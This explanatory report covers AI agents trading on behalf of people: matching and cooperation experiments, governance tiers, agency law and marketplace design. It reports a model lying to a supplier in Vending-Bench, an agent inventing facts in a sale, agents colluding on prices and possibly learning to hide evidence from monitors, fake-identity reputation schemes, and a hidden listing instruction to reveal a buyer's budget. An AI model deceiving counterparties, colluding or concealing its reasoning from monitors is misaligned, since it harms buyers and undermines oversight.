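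Agents departed from theory under another of the procedures, top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect swap the priority that employers give them. Being truthful is also the best strategy for applicants here, yet Gemini agents were truthful only about 70% to 90% of the time. In some job-market settings, fewer than half of the results were efficient, meaning that no applicant could do better without another doing worse. A much simpler rule, which ignores what employers want and lets applicants choose in a random order, was efficient at least 99% of the time in every setting, and agents had no trouble understanding it.

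Efficiency also depended on how the prompt described the market. Across all the procedures, results were efficient 60% of the time for a job market and 67% for schools or nurseries, although the preferences were identical.

In all the central procedures, only the applicants' agents chose what to report. Deferred acceptance does not protect honest employers as it does honest applicants, and the economist Alvin Roth proved that no procedure can always give stable results and make honesty safe for both sides. The researchers told each agent exactly what its principal wanted. Real agents often misjudge what their principals want, as they did in Project Swap, and an honest report of the wrong ranking can still put someone in the wrong job.

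### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Matching works when one body can collect everyone's rankings and decide. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party chooses its own move and can gain at the other's expense. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of getting agents to cooperate despite that incentive. They tested six models in four games and told every agent to maximise its own points.

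In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other side 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead of nothing. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other side does.

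A mediator can achieve the same without payments. Each agent can let the mediator choose its move, knowing the plan the mediator has published. For example, the plan may be to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect otherwise. An agent that doesn't delegate then gets a payoff of at most 1, while one that does can get 2. The agents wrote the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves, then voted on which to use.

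The other two methods rely on memory. With repetition, the same agents have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they can see what happened in the last three rounds. With reputation, each agent gets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. A fuller version of reputation also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners.

In the table, 0% is what agents earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The Gemini column is for the version without extended reasoning.

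| | All six models | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 7% | 13% | 11% | 14% | −13% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | 9% | 27% | 28% | 26% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | 20% | 38% | 33% | 34% |
| Repetition | 59% | 65% | 62% | 59% | 50% |
| Mediator | 70% | 85% | 86% | 76% | 24% |
| Contract | 80% | 114% | 56% | 83% | 45% |

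Without any arrangement, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and did worse than it would have if all the models had defected, because the others took advantage of it.

Contracts produced the most cooperation but divided the gains unevenly. Gemini earned more than it would have under full cooperation, because contracts can transfer points between agents. Claude earned about half as much as Gemini, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". A market that offers contracts might therefore increase the total surplus but also widen the agent-quality gap. Mediators benefited the newer models more equally but did little for GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate. In some cases GPT-4o worked out the best move but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

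The researchers also simulated users who gradually switch to whichever model earns the most. With repetition, mediators or contracts, average earnings rose to at least 99% of the full-cooperation level, while with no arrangement they fell to 2%. So cooperation can survive competition between models if a suitable arrangement is in place. But the users could choose only among these six models, none of which had been built to exploit the others.

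The weak results for reputation are the most worrying for markets where strangers trade, because these often depend on reviews. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. If that holds in real markets, a seller with a decent record could do better by starting again under a new name.

Records are also easy to fake. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers four identities and uses three of them to praise the fourth. Their report cites security researchers who could confirm only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook.

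Contracts worked partly because the software running the game enforced every payment. Real agents would need a court, or a service that holds deposits. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion against everyone else. A deposit service could enforce a cartel, for example, if two sellers agreed that whichever one cut its price must pay the other. A court would refuse to enforce a price-fixing contract, but software that releases deposits automatically would enforce it unless somebody had programmed it to check for price fixing.

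### Three levels of control

Who can set up these arrangements depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow shared rules, which they may write together or accept from a marketplace. In open environments, agents meet with no common authority over them.

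In one of the report's examples, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one.

If the seller is another division of the same company, investigators can read both agents' logs and trace each agent to a named member of staff. The company can then cancel the order because it controls both sides.

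In the original example, the seller is a different company in an online marketplace, so the buyer cannot read the seller's logs or recall an order on its own authority. The marketplace can help by requiring both companies to sign records of what their agents did, by holding each order for a cooling-off period, and by settling disputes. If it does none of this, the buyer depends on the seller's goodwill or the courts.

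On the open web, nobody can make the seller identify itself, keep records or wait before shipping. Its agent may disappear and return under another name.

| The two agents belong to | How the buyer finds out what happened | How the buyer undoes the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| One company | It reads both agents' logs | It cancels the order |
| Two companies in one marketplace | It joins its own log to the seller's signed records, if the marketplace requires them | It uses the cooling-off period or dispute process, if there is one |
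| Strangers on the open web | It has only its own log | It has to persuade or sue a seller that it may be unable to identify |

The buyer can make its agent check the limit again just before it commits, a control that works equally well in all three rows. The buyer can also require a person to approve large purchases. By contrast, a safety lead can supervise only one firm's agents, and a delivery platform's check for unread messages works only within that platform.

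A company can move to a riskier tier without noticing. It may build a customer-service agent for human customers and test it only with them. Once a customer sends an agent instead, the company is dealing with software it doesn't control and hasn't tested.

Another reason for shared rules is collusion. Most failures hurt the company whose agent fails, so it has a reason to prevent them, but a seller makes more money when its agent colludes to keep prices high. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared rules to require every seller to monitor its agents' messages and reasoning, and the marketplace to look for prices that move together. They also warn against using the monitoring results to train the agents, because that could teach the agents to hide the evidence.

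### Whose deal it is and who pays

If a human employee had bought the servers, the courts would apply agency law. An employee has actual authority to do what the employer has told them to do, and apparent authority to do what the employer has led the other side to believe they may do. A company that quietly lowers an employee's spending limit may still have to honour a larger order, because the seller had no way of knowing about the change.

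Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, treats programs as tools of the people who use them. On that view the company bought the servers itself, and it may find it even harder to argue that its software went too far.

American law also addresses the objection that no human agreed to the deal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. Ordinary law still determines the content of the contract and most questions about mistakes.

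Another section lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with a company's program undo the transaction, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error and they act promptly. This helps a person who types 100 instead of 10, but it is less clear that it helps someone whose own shopping agent orders 100 by mistake.

The best-known case about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable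 care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement, not a contract made by software. But false statements are a realistic risk when agents act for others. If the Project Deal agent that made up a house move had instead made up a car's service history, and the buyer had relied on it, the owner would have had trouble blaming the software.

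Later developments have mostly followed the same approach. In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system. An optional article makes an exception for actions that this person could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity also treated the agent as the user's tool, though under anti-hacking law.

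The exception for unexpected actions raises a hard question about what a party "knew" when software negotiated for it. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a trading program sold cryptocurrency in 2017 at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange, which then reversed the trades. The exchange argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that the seller should not profit from it. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the seller's programmer had known and upheld the trades.

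That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules. An LLM agent decides what to offer during the negotiation, so there may be no programmer whose knowledge settles the matter. However, the agent's notes could be better evidence than a programmer's memory. If a buyer's agent writes that a $65 price for a car is probably a typing error and accepts at once, its principal will struggle to claim that the offer looked genuine.

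The person or company using the agent will usually have to pay first and then try to recover the money from the developer. A new European directive, due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation for defective software without proving that its maker was careless. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not the loss to a shopper whose agent pays too much.

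### What developers ask of their models

Developers also write rules for their models, and some of these are stricter than the law. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should behave, including when it negotiates for one person with an AI agent that represents another. In that case, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent its interests. Claude does not have to follow the other agent's instructions, and can treat that agent with suspicion if it turns hostile.

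Suppose Claude is buying the bicycle for someone who would pay up to $70, and the seller asks whether $50 is the limit. Claude can decline to answer, but it should not say yes. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer could usually bluff, because a statement about what settlement a client would accept does not ordinarily count as a statement of material fact. A principal who wants an agent to bluff may therefore get less from Claude than from a human negotiator, but the other side can trust what Claude says more.

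OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The versions published in 2025 gave no authority by default to instructions found in web pages, files or tool outputs, which a model should treat as information. For example, if a seller's listing contains a hidden instruction to reveal the buyer's budget, the model should ignore it. This rule mainly protects the principal, whereas Anthropic's honesty rule also protects the counterparty.

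Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lied to a supplier in Vending-Bench. A counterparty may not know which model it is dealing with, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to follow different rules. A marketplace that wants honest agents will have to set its own standard and penalise those who break it.

### Who should set the rules

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues for designing agent markets deliberately. If nobody does, they expect a large agent economy to emerge on its own with few barriers between it and the human economy, so a crash among agents could quickly hurt people. They propose markets with a boundary that people can open or close. Inside these markets, they propose auctions in which every person's agent starts with the same budget. The idea of equal budgets comes from the philosopher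 Ronald Dworkin.

Suppose the members of a tennis club each get 100 credits a month, and their agents bid for court times. Ana can play only on Tuesdays, so her agent bids 60 for a Tuesday evening. Ben doesn't mind when he plays, so his agent drops out of the bidding for Tuesday at 20 and gets Wednesday for 10, which leaves him 90 credits for the rest of the month. A wealthier member can't use money to outbid Ana, because the club doesn't sell credits.

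If members can buy credits with money, the wealthier ones regain their advantage. Even with equal budgets, a member with a stronger agent may get more court time. Members also cannot use credits that work only inside the club to buy things elsewhere, such as a bicycle. Such auctions seem best suited to sharing something that one body already controls, such as courts, computing time or appointments.

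Platforms can already set rules for most online trade. A marketplace can delay orders, suspend a seller or pause trading if thousands of agents switch to the same supplier at once. But it also has its own interests. Amazon, for example, earns money from advertising. A marketplace that takes a 10% commission earns $6.50 on a bicycle sold for $65 and $5.50 on one sold for $55. Unless high prices drive customers away, it has little reason to break up collusion between its sellers.

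Several independent bodies could instead divide authority between them. One might issue agents' identities, while others keep records of their conduct or settle disputes. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance and see it as the main way to build trust in open environments. No single company could then shape all the rules in its favour. But joining is voluntary, so an agent with something to hide can stay out.

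Parts of such a system exist. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. But no widely trusted body issues identities to agents in general. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to one that Let's Encrypt filled by giving websites free security certificates, which helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. They suggest a standards body with government funding might do the same for agents, but none has taken on the job.

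Platforms will probably set most of the rules first, because only they can already enforce them. If so, the most useful way to divide power in the near future may be to let an outside body inspect a platform's records and hear appeals against its decisions.

All three designs have the problem that Baronchelli raised, which is that principals authorise each bargain but nobody authorises the terms that become standard. Suppose a shop sells a lamp for $50 and takes $2 off if the buyer gives up the right to return it. A thousand buyers' agents accept, each with its principal's permission. The shop then stops accepting returns, since almost nobody asks for them, and its competitors do the same. The next buyer would pay $2 to keep the right but can't find a shop that offers it.

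Better approval screens would not have prevented this, because every buyer would have approved. Contract law would not help either, since none of the thousand contracts is defective. Someone would have to notice how the terms were changing across the market and have the power to stop it. A platform could see the change in its own data, but on the open web the change might go unnoticed until the old terms were gone. For returns, the European Union already has a solution that does not depend on anyone noticing the change. People who buy goods online generally have 14 days to change their minds, and they cannot waive that right, so their agents cannot bargain it away.
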